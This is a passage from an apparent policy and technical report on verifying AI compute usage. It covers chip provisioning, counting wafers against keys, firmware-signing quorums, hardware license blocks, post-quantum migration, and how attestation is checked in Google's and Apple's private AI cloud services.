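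For international agreements, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose joint oversight of the factories that make a special security processor. Each major bloc would keep a representative on site. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor, at a facility chosen at random for each one. Officers from two agencies of one government would not reassure a foreign rival, and neither would the US Defense Department's Trusted Foundry Program, which Baker and colleagues mention as a possible source of chips from a maker that the verifier trusts.

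They would also examine a random sample of about 1 in 1,000 finished devices in detail. The sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, but under 10% if there were 100. Sampling at this rate could detect large-scale fraud but would probably miss a few dozen altered chips.

### Apple's outside observer

Apple already lets an outsider watch it certify its own hardware. Its Private Cloud Compute service handles AI requests from iPhones and other Apple devices. Apple designs the servers' chips, runs the service and issues the certificates, much as an AI developer would if it operated its own fleet.

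Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company takes high-resolution images of each server's components at the factory before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data center, several Apple teams compare data from independent sources while an observer not affiliated with Apple watches. The server gets a certificate for keys rooted in a secret inside its chip only after these checks. A user's device will not send data to a server without a valid certificate.

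Apple also commissioned an independent examination of this process. According to EY's *Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), members of three separate Apple teams must act together to issue certificates, and each server must pass five checks. One ceremony may cover thousands of servers, so software automates most of the steps. The software also checks that the offline signing devices have issued no certificates outside the ceremonies, which guards against keys that belong to no real server. EY found that Apple's controls were effective from May 2025 through April 2026.

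This is better evidence than a company's word, but a regulator could not adopt it unchanged. EY intends the report for Apple, members of Apple's security research program and its enterprise customers, and according to a notice, other readers may not rely on it. Everyone who must agree before a certificate is issued works for Apple, while the observer watches. The process also begins with finished chips, so it would not show the observer or the auditor whether someone had copied a chip's secret during manufacture.

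An AI developer could require its observer's key for every signing ceremony. The company could then no longer certify an extra thousand keys in private. This would add little delay, because certification happens after production.

### Counting wafers against keys

Even perfect provisioning protects only the chips that go through it. A company could build accelerators and never register them, or get endorsements for keys that belong to no real chip. An unregistered chip computes as fast as a registered one unless something else, such as a license, restricts it.

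To find missing chips, an outsider could compare the number of keys with the number of dies the foundry printed. If a company orders 2,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, for example, the foundry prints 120,000 dies.

| Stage | Chips lost | Chips left |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry prints the dies | – | 120,000 |
| Wafer test | 36,000 | 84,000 |
| Packaging and first tests, before chips get keys | 3,000 | 81,000 |
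| Later tests, after chips get keys | 1,000 | 80,000 |

The registry should list 81,000 keys. The company should have revoked the 1,000 that belong to scrapped chips, and it should be able to show 80,000 working accelerators. If the foundry had installed the keys at the wafer test instead, 84,000 dies would have received them and the company would have had to revoke 4,000.

If 36,000 dies failed the wafer test, a dishonest company could report 38,400 failures and have the 2,400 working dies packaged elsewhere. Every later figure would be 2,400 lower, so the count would still balance. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, as in the earlier example, these 2,400 chips could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about four months.

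An outsider cannot work out the true failure rate from theory, because it varies between designs and changes as the foundry gains experience. Someone independent would have to see the test results, collect the failed dies and watch them being destroyed. Serial numbers would help, because an inspector could ask what happened to a particular die instead of comparing totals. In OpenTitan's design, each die can get a unique identifier as early as the wafer test, well before it has a key. Caliptra has a "scrap" state in which a chip permanently erases its secrets, but an inspector would still want to see the chip itself.

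The company could also order 40 wafers that it never declared. At the same failure rate, these would produce 1,680 good dies, none of which would appear in its records. The count therefore has to start with the foundry's figures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international registry to which both chipmakers and fabrication plants would report production volumes, so a discrepancy could reveal the extra wafers. The registry would not be enough if the foundry lied too, but the paper also proposes tracking the critical equipment and components that chip factories buy.

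Chip designers similarly worry that foundries will make extra chips and sell them. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017) describes a defense in which a new chip does not work until the designer unlocks it. The chip generates its own key pair, and the foundry sends the public key to the designer, who uses it to encrypt an unlocking key for that chip. If a regulator did the unlocking, it could in principle count every working chip. But all the chips share an underlying key, and a foundry that learned it could make chips with the key already wired in. An AI developer that designed the lock would know the key from the start.

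The two frauds are harder to detect together. Suppose the company hides 1,000 real accelerators and registers 1,000 keys that it keeps on a server. There are 80,000 working chips and 80,000 valid keys, so the totals match. An inspector could look for the false keys by picking registered keys at random and asking to see each chip sign a message while cut off from the network. A sample of 300 keys would include at least one of the 1,000 false ones about 98% of the time. Finding the hidden accelerators is harder, because the inspector can only sample chips in buildings that the company has declared.

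A real count would also be messier than this example, because wafers spend months in production, finished dies wait in storage, and broken accelerators go back for repair. The figures would disagree somewhat on any given day, and a company hiding a few hundred chips could blame the gap on these delays. The inspector would have to follow each batch until every die in it was either in a declared data center or destroyed.

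## Who signs the firmware and who can block a change

Whoever signs an accelerator's firmware can override almost every other safeguard on the chip. In the earlier example, new firmware could report 400 hours when the counter had recorded 700, and the chip would sign the false total with its genuine key. New firmware could also remove a location check written in firmware.

An outside verifier with its own reference values can detect unapproved firmware, but only if the chip is running it during a check. Between checks, the company could restart the chip with doctored firmware, lower the stored usage total, and restart with the approved version. Frequent reports would limit the company to erasing usage since the last report. But unless the hardware protects the total from firmware, outsiders who run the verifier also need a way to stop unapproved firmware from starting.

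### Signature checks and version numbers

When a machine with one of Google's Titan chips powers on, Titan holds back the processor or accelerator it guards. Titan's read-only code verifies Titan's own firmware, which then verifies the guarded chip's boot firmware and lets that chip start. Titan also verifies new boot firmware whenever someone installs it.

Google keeps the private key for Titan's firmware in an offline hardware security module and requires a quorum to approve its use, which makes it hard for one corrupt employee to sign firmware alone. But Titan checks only a single signature, so it would also accept firmware that somebody signed with a copy of the key, without the quorum's approval. Google also signs the accelerator's firmware, where a meter would probably be, but does not describe a quorum for that key.

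A signature on old firmware stays valid. If version 7 has a bug that lets an engineer alter the meter's total, and version 8 fixes it, the company could reinstall version 7 to bring the bug back. To prevent this, Titan and Caliptra use a security version number, which is part of the signed firmware and goes up when a release fixes a security hole. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the main specification for that root of trust, the chip stores the lowest acceptable number in fuses and refuses firmware with a lower one, even if its signature is valid. Because fuses are permanent, the minimum can only rise. The fuses must allow at least 64 increases, enough for a little over five years at one a month.

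Rollback protection stops thieves and careless operators from using old firmware, but it does not restrain the signer, who chooses the version number. The company could put a new number on old code, or fix a vulnerability without raising the number. Caliptra also has a fuse that turns rollback protection off, for operators who handle it elsewhere. The chip's certificate covers that fuse's setting, so a verifier can reject chips with the fuse blown.

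Caliptra can also replace most of its own firmware without a restart. A company could use this to switch from approved version A to doctored version B and back again. The specification therefore has the chip keep a cumulative record. With each new version, the chip updates the record by hashing the old record together with the new version's hash. In a toy version, the record starts at 0, and the chip doubles it, adds the new hash, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. If A's hash is 4 and B's is 9, loading A twice gives 4 and then 12, while loading A, B and A again gives 4, 17 and 15. The company has to supply a log of versions that reproduces the record, and with a real hash function it could not find one that leaves out B. But a full restart clears the record, so the trick with two restarts would still work.

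### Debug modes and revoked keys

A debug port lets someone bypass the firmware signature. Under CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification for the start-up code, a finished chip that receives a request to open the port sends out its identifier and a fresh random number, then waits for an authorization token. Once the port is open, the chip replaces its device secret with a publicly known debugging value, so it cannot sign reports under its own identity until a full restart.

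The accelerator around Caliptra also has debug ports. The main specification requires that opening them clear Caliptra's secrets, but the accelerator's designer has to build that connection. In a self-operated fleet, the designer is the company whose engineers would use the ports.

Companies also need a way to retire a stolen signing key. Caliptra's fuses hold a hash of a list of the vendor's public keys, including four of the elliptic-curve type that is now standard. Nobody can add a key after manufacture, but blowing more fuses revokes one, and the company then signs with the next key on the list.

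Any one of the four elliptic-curve keys can produce the elliptic-curve part of the vendor's signature. If the company gave one of them to a regulator, the regulator could help approve firmware but could not block it, because the company could use one of the other three.

### Caliptra's second signature

Caliptra does have a place for a party that can block changes, because its firmware needs signatures from both the vendor and the owner. With the vendor's signature, the manufacturer vouches that the firmware is genuine. With the owner's, the customer makes sure that nobody installs an update it has not authorized. Before running the firmware, the chip does the following:

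1. It compares the vendor's list of public keys with the hash in its fuses and checks that nobody has revoked the key in use.
2. It compares the owner's public keys with a second hash in its fuses, unless those fuses are blank.
3. It verifies the vendor's signature and then the owner's.
4. It hashes each piece of firmware and compares the result with the signed table of contents.
5. It compares the security version number with the minimum in the fuses.

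When one company is both vendor and owner, it signs the firmware twice. The second signature still offers some protection against a thief who has stolen only one key, but it gives a regulator no more assurance than one signature would.

If an outsider held the owner's key instead, the company would write the firmware and sign it as vendor, and the outsider would countersign. Because any installation would need both signatures, the outsider could block a change but could not install its own firmware on the company's chips.

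For this to work, the chip's fuses must hold the hash of the outsider's key. If they are blank, the chip accepts whatever owner's key comes with the firmware. These fuses can stay blank until after delivery, so the outsider would want someone to blow them during provisioning, before the company could put in the hash of its own key. The chip's certificates cover the owner's key and whether the fuses fix it, so a verifier can check this later.

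The two signatures also apply only to Caliptra's own firmware. In what CHIPS Alliance calls passive mode, the accelerator's start-up code decides what else may run, and Caliptra only records it. In subsystem mode, Caliptra checks the rest of the firmware against a signed list, using keys that come with Caliptra's own firmware. An outsider would have to insist on subsystem mode and on a say over that list. Otherwise, the company could change the meter's firmware without touching Caliptra.

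### Handing over a chip with OpenTitan

OpenTitan, the other open-source root of trust, lets a chip change owners. Its owner is whoever may sign the firmware that runs after the first boot stages. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes the steps:

1. The current owner erases its secrets and signs a command to unlock the chip. The command includes a random number specific to that chip and that period of ownership.
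2. The new owner creates its own keys. Either the previous owner or the chip's creator endorses the public keys with a signature.
3. At the next restart, the chip checks the endorsement, generates a new random owner secret and stores the new keys.
4. The chip starts the new owner's firmware. If that works, it disables the previous owner's keys and locks itself.

An AI developer could use this procedure to hand its chips to a regulator for the duration of a treaty. The chip's creator can endorse a new owner but cannot unlock a chip someone else owns, so the developer could not take the chips back without the regulator's signature. A verifier would also notice a transfer, because the chip's attestations show when it is unlocked, and the chip gets a new owner identity afterwards.

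The weak point is that the company, as the chip's creator, still signs an early boot stage that checks the unlock command and the owner's keys. It could sign a version that ignores the lock. OpenTitan also offers a fixed-owner mode that disables ownership transfers, but the owner's keys are then stored in that same stage. The regulator would therefore need some control over that stage as well.

Ownership also gives a regulator more work and more power than Caliptra's second signature does. As owner, the regulator would have to sign every later update, and it could install firmware that the company had never approved. A company would probably accept the second signature more readily, because it gives the regulator only a veto.

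### How many signers

If the company and one outsider must both sign, either can hold up an update. Suppose each is independently unavailable 5% of the time. Both are available 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so the rule fails 9.75% of the time. A 2-of-3 rule fails only if at least two holders are missing:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%

That makes the 2-of-3 rule about 13 times less likely to fail.

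Corruption needs a different calculation, because a company that wants to cheat will sign its own doctored firmware. Suppose each outsider independently has a 5% chance of being willing to sign it too.

| Who must sign | Chance that an honest update has to wait | Chance that doctored firmware gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The company alone | 5% | 100% |
| The company and one outsider | 9.75% | 5% |
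| Any 2 of the company and two outsiders | 0.73% | 9.75% |
| Any 3 of the company and four outsiders | 0.12% | 1.4% |
| The company and any 2 of three outsiders | 5.7% | 0.73% |

The 2-of-3 rule with the company as one member is easier to corrupt than a single outsider's veto, because the company needs only one of the two outsiders to agree. It also lets those two sign firmware against the company's wishes.

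The last rule fits Caliptra best. The company would hold the vendor's key, and three outsiders would share control of the owner's key. The company's own absences account for most of the 5.7%, and it can reduce those itself. The outsiders would hold up the company only 0.73% of the time.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the holders are independent. If an event such as a cyberattack or a failure in a service they all use makes all three outsiders unavailable 1% of the time, they fail about 1.7% of the time instead of 0.73%. If two of the three answer to the same government and always act together, they can approve or block anything regardless of the third, and both percentages rise to 5%. Choosing holders in different countries, with different employers and different equipment, would therefore help more than adding a fourth or fifth similar one.

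### What an outside signer would have to read

A signer is a safeguard only if they review what the company sends before approving it. They would have to examine the code that reads the counter, checks licenses, controls debugging and decides which keys to trust, and someone would have to explain to them how the hardware behaves.

Suppose the meter's counter is 32 bits wide, so it returns to zero after 2^32 cycles. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, this happens every 2.9 seconds. Firmware that reads the counter every two seconds can correct for it. If an update changes the interval to five seconds, perhaps "to save power", the firmware misses one full turn of the counter each time. It records only 3.2 billion of every 7.5 billion cycles, so 700 hours are counted as about 299. The change is a single digit in the source code, and it could even be an honest mistake.

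The signer also has to know that the firmware matches the source code, because the chip runs the compiled version, which is very hard for people to read. Reproducible builds solve most of this problem. The company publishes or shares the source code, the compiler version and all the settings, and sets up the build so that it always produces exactly the same file. The signer then compiles the code independently and checks that the resulting file has the same hash as the company's. Ordinary builds often fail this test for harmless reasons, such as a date that the compiler inserts.

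The table of contents in Caliptra's firmware lists a hash of each image and an identifier for the version of the source code behind it. The identifier is only the builder's claim, but the signer can test it by rebuilding that version and comparing the hashes. Caliptra's own firmware is open source, but an accelerator's other firmware usually is not, so the company would have to show that source code to the signer in confidence. The builder and the signer should also use compilers from separate sources, because a shared compiler that someone has tampered with could add the same hidden code to both builds.

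If the signer takes three days to read a security patch carefully, attackers who know about the vulnerability have three days to use it. For urgent patches, the signer could first check that the hashes of the images containing the meter and the license check had not changed, sign the same day, and read the rest afterwards. This would be reasonably safe only if the hardware kept other firmware out of the meter's memory.

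If the later reading revealed a problem, the emergency version would still have a valid signature. The next release would need a higher security version number, and the signer would have to confirm that the company had installed it and raised the minimum in every chip's fuses. The signer should also count emergencies, since a company that declares one every week is probably avoiding review.

### License keys that firmware cannot override

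In Petrie's 2024 design, the firmware signer can remove the license check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) moves the check into thousands of small security blocks in the circuit. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data.

Each block keeps its own usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a 128-bit random number, and the chip's owner sends it to the license issuer, who signs a license for that number. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops the operation it controls. As in attestation, the random number prevents reuse, in this case of an old license.

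The issuer's public key is part of the circuit, so neither firmware nor fuses can replace it. Using the chip without a license would require disabling most of the licensing blocks without damaging the logic beside them. The company could still have designed a path around the blocks, so Petrie recommends auditing the layout and taking apart a sample of finished chips.

The company would depend much more on the license issuer's private key than on a firmware key. If the outsiders who sign firmware disappear, the chips keep running the last approved version, but if the license key is lost, every chip stops for good. A thief who gets the license key can issue unlimited licenses. Petrie suggests encrypted backups in several places, a quorum of independent parties, and different keys for different batches of chips.

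A quorum could not approve licenses one by one. Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licenses per block per day, which comes to about 23,000 signatures a second. Machines would have to sign the licenses, and the quorum would decide which chips those machines may serve. The machines would run around the clock, so they would be easier to attack than an offline key that signs firmware a few times a year.

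Petrie proposes that licenses last for days, to allow time to restore a broken connection. A longer license also gives a company more time to ignore a refusal. In three days, ten thousand chips as fast as those in the earlier examples could do about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. A chip that loses power needs new licenses immediately, no matter how much time was left on its old ones.

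### Replacing keys and algorithms

The features that prevent a company from changing an outsider's key also make it hard to replace that key when its mathematics can be broken. In the toy RSA example, the public key was 3 and 33. Anyone who notices that 33 is 3 × 11 can calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, then find the private key, 7, because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. Factoring the huge numbers in real RSA keys is too slow on ordinary computers, but a large quantum computer could do it, and could also break elliptic-curve signatures. Post-quantum signatures rely on other mathematics.

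The danger began to look closer in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the US government's post-quantum standards did not share the weaknesses. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

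The US National Security Agency connected these findings to the keys that governance features need, warning that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase and that owners might have to replace the hardware (NSA, 2026). Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which all design their own accelerators, supported a faster transition in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), the government's standards agency, NIST, had already decided before these announcements to deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at all approved key sizes after 2030.

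A regulator would worry that the developer might forge the regulator's signature. If the developer's models found a way to do this, the developer could approve its own firmware in the regulator's name, and the chip would accept it. The developer would have little reason to report the weakness.

OpenTitan's ownership transfer uses RSA and elliptic-curve keys, both vulnerable to quantum computers. Petrie's main security block also uses an elliptic-curve key, which is built into the circuit and cannot be updated. He therefore recommends mixing in blocks that use post-quantum algorithms, blocks that share a secret key with the issuer, and blocks that use no cryptography. An attacker who broke one algorithm would then unlock only some of the blocks, and the chip would still not work properly.

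Caliptra can require both an elliptic-curve signature and a post-quantum one, so a forger would have to break both. The post-quantum signature can use either ML-DSA or LMS, a scheme that builds signatures from hashes. An LMS key in Caliptra can sign 32,768 times, and the signer must never use the same part of it twice, because that could let others forge signatures. The owner gets one such key, which would last about 90 years if it signed one firmware update a day, but under two seconds if it signed 23,000 licenses a second. LMS therefore suits an outsider who countersigns firmware but not one who issues licenses.

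Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, called agility, the ability to change algorithms, the real measure of readiness, rather than faith in any single algorithm. That is good advice for ordinary users, but a company that runs its own chips and can replace the outsider's algorithm may also be able to replace the outsider's key. It would be safer to put several of the outsider's keys into the fuses at the start, each based on different mathematics, and to let only the outsider retire any of them.

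## Who checks the attestation in Google's and Apple's private AI services

Google already uses attestation on its own TPUs to convince people outside the company that it cannot see their data. Its Private AI Compute service, launched in November 2025, sends AI requests that are too demanding for a phone to Gemini models in Google's data centers, and Google promises that only the user can see the data. A user deciding whether to believe this is in much the same position as a regulator deciding whether to believe a usage report, because Google designs the accelerators, writes the software and runs the machines. The launch announcement, *Private AI Compute*, presents this "one integrated Google tech stack" as a strength.

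### One request from phone to TPU

Suppose a phone asks for a summary of a long recording. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a technical brief, and a review that Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, together describe what happens next:

1. A Google server checks a certificate that the phone's manufacturer built into the device, and signs an anonymous token. The phone shows this token to a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, which hides the phone's internet address from Google.
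2. Through the relay, the phone opens an encrypted connection to a frontend server. The phone's software comes with a public key, and only a server that can use the matching private key can read the request.
3. The private key stays in Keystore, Google's internal service for storing keys. Keystore decrypts data for the frontend server only if the server has an authorization token from Borg Prime, the scheduler for all the work on Google's network.
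4. Borg Prime issues that token after checking the frontend server's attestation, which has to show that the approved software is running in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on a genuine AMD processor.
5. The frontend server passes the request to another server, which chooses a TPU machine. The servers identify themselves to each other with keys that Borg Prime has vouched for.
6. The TPU machine has to pass attestation too, using keys that Google bound to its Titan security chip at the factory. Google compares the result with "internal reference values" and gives the machine the credentials it needs only if they match.
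7. The answer passes through a filter that enforces Google's content policies and returns to the phone.

The phone confirms only that the server can use a certain private key, and relies on Keystore and Borg Prime for the rest. In the terms of RFC 9334, the phone is the relying party, Borg Prime is the verifier, and Google supplies the reference values. AMD vouches for the processors in the frontend servers, but Google vouches for the Titan chips and the TPUs. Google describes the servers' attestation as "internal-facing".

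Google also protects the TPUs differently from the AMD processors. It describes a "hardened TPU platform" with properties comparable to a TEE's, but does not say that a TPU contains a TEE. According to Google, the platform has been available since the sixth generation of TPUs, runs only attested workloads, and does not let administrators open a command line.

The relay is the one step that depends on another company. Google's token server has to identify the phone so that it can limit abuse, but it must not be able to link the finished token to that phone later. A blind signature makes this possible. In the toy RSA key from earlier, the public numbers are 3 and 33 and the private number is 7. Suppose the token's hash is 2. The phone picks a random number, 5, and multiplies 2 by 5³ to get 250. It divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 19, to the server. The server signs 19 by raising it to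 the 7th power, dividing by 33 and returning the remainder, 13. The phone then multiplies 13 by 20, which undoes the multiplication by 5 because 5 × 20 leaves a remainder of 1. The result is 260, which leaves a remainder of 29, the correct signature for 2. The server received only 19 and returned only 13, so it cannot connect the finished token with the phone that requested it.

Anderson and colleagues found that this protects a user's identity even if all of Google tries to discover it, unless Cloudflare or Fastly helps. But if only one phone is using the service at a given moment, Google could still work out whose request it is.

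### What NCC Group examined

Ten NCC Group consultants worked on the review between April and September 2025. They spent 21 of the 100 person-days on the overall architecture, 64 on selected components and 15 on the public summary. Google provided documentation, code and a chat channel for questions.

The review left out the AMD-based computing platform, the apps on the phone, and the code for ALTS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between the servers. The architecture review covered the hardened TPU platform, but the detailed work dealt with software. The consultants did everything remotely, so they did not take a TPU apart.

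They reported 11 findings, none rated high or critical. Three were medium risk. Two would let an attacker exhaust a server's memory, and the third was the timing problem. Google said it was working on all three, and argued that the number of people using the service already makes timing attacks difficult.

Some of the less serious observations would matter more to a regulator. One function in Google's open-source connection library checks that an attestation belongs to the current connection, but it reported success when there was no valid attestation to check. The consultants did not expect this to happen in normal use, but they called the function "a bit fragile" and suggested that it fail instead. Google's instructions for auditors had a similar weakness. They explained how to find everything a particular key had endorsed, but not how to tell whether it was the right key, so an auditor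 following them could have approved software an attacker had signed.

The consultants also had to rely on Google for some of their evidence. They wanted to confirm that a crashing program would not save users' data to a file, but they did not have permission to inspect the relevant systems, so Google shared a screen and crashed the programs while they watched. Google also claimed in its documentation that only three programs handle users' raw data, but the consultants could not feasibly check this.

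Their most important observation was that auditors needed access to Google's internal systems, so "only Google, and external auditors granted access by Google, can verify" whether someone had compromised a component.

### Why Google could still read the data

Anderson and colleagues concluded that Google had strongly limited the risk of exposing users' data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". A rogue administrator would have to corrupt Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware, and each has procedures to stop one person from doing that. But the company could have Borg Prime authorize a modified frontend server that sends copies of the data elsewhere.

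The reviewers thought Google was bound to have this power in some form. A chip normally has to process data in readable form, so whoever designs the chip could add a hidden way to send the data out. Two mathematical methods avoid this problem, but neither is practical yet. The first, fully homomorphic encryption, lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. *OpenPcc* (2026), a proposal for a more open kind of private AI service, cites a system that runs a language model this way at about 0.2 tokens (fragments of words) a second. At that speed, a 300-token answer would take 25 minutes. The second method divides each computation among several companies so that no single company sees the data. The reviewers considered this infeasible too, because running an AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the tasks these methods can handle.

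This argument is convincing about the hardware, but it does not explain why Google also has to run the verifier. The reviewers defend Borg Prime on the grounds that Google has the ultimate power anyway, so it may as well use a system it already knows how to secure. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop rogue employees, but if the company itself is the suspect, it could cheat much more easily through the verifier than through the chip. To cheat through the chip, Google would have to plan a hidden circuit years in advance, build it into every TPU and hope that no laboratory found it. Cheating through Borg Prime would take a software change, which Google could leave in place for a week and then reverse.

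The reviewers considered it unavoidable that the chip sees everything, but this also isn't a problem for a usage report. A regulator needs to know that the reported number is correct, and an outside verifier can help with that. The regulator doesn't need to stop Google from seeing its own training data.

### Whether outsiders can inspect the evidence yet

At launch, Google published a hash of each server program in a public ledger before using it for real requests. This commits Google to a particular file, but a hash does not reveal what the file does or whether the servers are running it. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) lists what an auditor needs to check both: published source code, hashes of the programs built from it, hardware-signed attestations of what is running, and public logs that keep all this for later checks. Google's ledger provided the hashes.

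Google acknowledged in its brief that someone might modify the system without outsiders being able to detect it. It promised that a future release would let experts inspect attestation evidence from both the phone and the server and confirm that it listed only programs Google had endorsed for this service. It also promised to make more of the code and programs available for inspection.

By December 2026, Google had apparently kept only part of this promise. *OpenPcc* found that Google was still publishing neither the programs nor their source code. In September, Google announced that the service would gain a memory that follows users across devices. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory* that Google had also published an updated technical brief, a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Phones "will be able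 to" verify that the software is authentic before sending personal data. Google also invited privacy experts to review the design and its verification protocols, but Pogorelec does not report that they can inspect attestations from the running servers.

The phone's check would still be an improvement. If phones refused any server whose software was missing from the public record, Google could not use a doctored program without first publishing its hash, and anyone watching the record could ask what the new program was. Researchers would need to confirm that the phone does the check, since Google also supplies the checking software on its Pixel phones.

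According to Pogorelec, only the user's devices will hold the keys to data stored in the new memory, so Google could not read the data on its own disks. But a Google server still has to decrypt the data in a secure area each time a model uses it, and users depend on attestation to know what that server is running.

### Intel as the verifier for Confidential Space

Google offers another service in which a different company checks the attestation. Confidential Space lets customers process sensitive data on Google's cloud without giving Google access to it. Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025), in *Confidential Space Security Assessment*, another NCC Group review, tested a version that runs on Intel processors and uses Intel's attestation service, with the data stored at Amazon. It works like this:

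1. The processor measures the software in the protected virtual machine and signs the result.
2. Intel's service checks the signature, the certificates and the revocation list, and compares the measurements with reference values.
3. If everything matches, Intel issues a signed token.
4. Amazon checks the token against rules that the customer has set, such as the hash of the customer's program, and only then gives access to the data.

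Pey and colleagues found no major vulnerabilities and concluded that the arrangement "eliminates the need to place implicit trust in Google". That is a little too strong, because in their own threat model Google signs the reference values Intel uses. Intel confirms that the values come from Google, but if Google approved altered firmware, an honest verifier at Intel would accept it. Pey and colleagues considered this threat only from an insider or a foreign state. They suggested requiring several people to approve each change, but Google as a company could still approve altered firmware.

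An attacker who corrupted Intel's service would still need an accomplice at Google. But whoever controls the reference values at Google can mislead Intel without Intel's help. A regulator copying this design would therefore want an outsider to approve the reference values too.

The rules a customer sets at Amazon are a useful independent check, but the customer can get them wrong. Google provides a debug version of the virtual machine's system software that allows remote logins, and the customer's rules have to exclude it explicitly. If the customer forgets, a program running on the debug version could get access to the data. The reviewers found no safeguard against this mistake. A regulator would have to take the same care in writing its own rules.

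### Apple's service in Google's data centers

Apple's Private Cloud Compute originally ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's own data centers. Apple publishes the server software so that researchers can inspect it, but *OpenPcc* objects that the operator and the root of trust are the same party. The paper makes the same criticism of Google, yet its comparison table gives Google full marks for separating the operator from the root of trust, perhaps because Google's service uses AMD processors.

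In June 2026, Apple announced that it would also run the service on Google Cloud, where it controls neither the building nor the chips. These machines have Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors, together with Google's Titan chips, so the arrangement tells us nothing directly about TPUs. It does show what a large company asks for when someone else runs the hardware. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the main conditions:

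- Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the service. It can add entries but cannot secretly change or remove old ones.
- For any component that could leak users' data, the attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors.
- Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved, and Apple publishes all of it for inspection.
- Researchers can get access to live servers in a special research mode.

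Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer. According to Google's account of the project, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), the two companies developed open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders could inspect that layer too.

InfoQ (2026) concluded that an attacker who compromised only Intel, Nvidia or Google could not break the chain of verification. For example, if Google's Titan chip reported approved firmware and the Intel processor reported something else, the mismatch would reveal the attack. But Google also operates the machines, so anyone who suspects Google can't rely on its root of trust and has to depend on another vendor's.

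| Service | Who runs the machines | Who made the AI chips | Who approves the software | Who checks the attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI Compute | Google | Google | Google | Google's Borg Prime |
| Confidential Space with Intel's service | Google | No AI chips in the version tested | Google for the system software, the customer for the program | Intel, then Amazon under the customer's rules |
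| Private Cloud Compute on Apple's chips | Apple | Apple | Apple | The user's Apple device |
| Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Google | Nvidia | Apple | The user's Apple device |

The last arrangement is the closest to what a regulator would want, because Apple does not have to accept Google's word about which machines exist, which software is acceptable or whether an attestation is valid. A regulator could ask for the same independence on all three points when a developer operates its own fleet, but it would have more trouble getting a second root of trust. In a machine with a TPU and a Titan chip, both chips come from Google, and the host processor may be the only important chip from another company.

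The AMD host processor in Google's TPU 8tx could be a step toward checks that are independent of Google. According to TechRadar, AMD's technology checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it access to protected memory. But if the TPU proves its identity with a certificate from Google, the check still relies on Google to vouch for its own chip. Important security details of the 8tx remain unpublished.

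### From protecting users to checking the company

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) argues that private AI services could provide much of the technology needed to oversee AI. An auditor would check a server in nearly the same way a user's phone does. Because customers want privacy, companies also have a commercial reason to solve the difficult problems, such as protecting a model too large for one chip. If this argument is right, governments could add requirements to existing systems instead of asking companies to build new ones at a loss.

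Google DeepMind has already tried using cryptographically secure environments to make benchmark results more trustworthy (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, August 2026). Attested TPUs, public records of software and encrypted connections between servers would also be useful for governance features.

The main difference is whom the system has to stop. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* lists the attackers that its hardware defends against, and the company itself is not among them: a rogue insider with physical access, a rogue insider with access to software, and an outsider who has broken in. Many of the defenses, such as requiring two employees to approve a sensitive action, assume that the second employee will object, but management can instruct both employees if it wants the meter to show a lower number.

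A phone can also withhold its data from a server that fails attestation. A regulator has no similar leverage over a company that trains a model on its own chips, because the company needs nothing from the regulator and training continues even if attestation fails. The regulator would need either a legal penalty for failed checks or a license that the chips cannot run without.

Users can also sometimes test a privacy promise without attestation. Miller describes a 2026 campaign in which the security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets into prompts and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, then disconnected three providers, apparently including one that runs only TEE-based services. A regulator cannot plant fake secrets in a training run in the same way, because the company supplies all the data.

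Some features of a private service would hinder a regulator. Google designed Private AI Compute to delete each request when it finished and to hide which phone had sent it, but a meter has to keep its total for months and identify its chip. A user also needs to trust only the server that handles their request, while a regulator has to know about every accelerator in the fleet.

Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that outsiders cannot audit the hardware. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* suggests that such audits are far off. Its author spent a long time reverse-engineering Nvidia's security features but was held back by a lack of public documentation, and found little public information on how Google had extended such protection to TPUs. Cryptographers can prove, without relying on the hardware, that a particular model produced an answer, but Gloria Z notes that this slows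 the model by several orders of magnitude.

### When the operator owns the building

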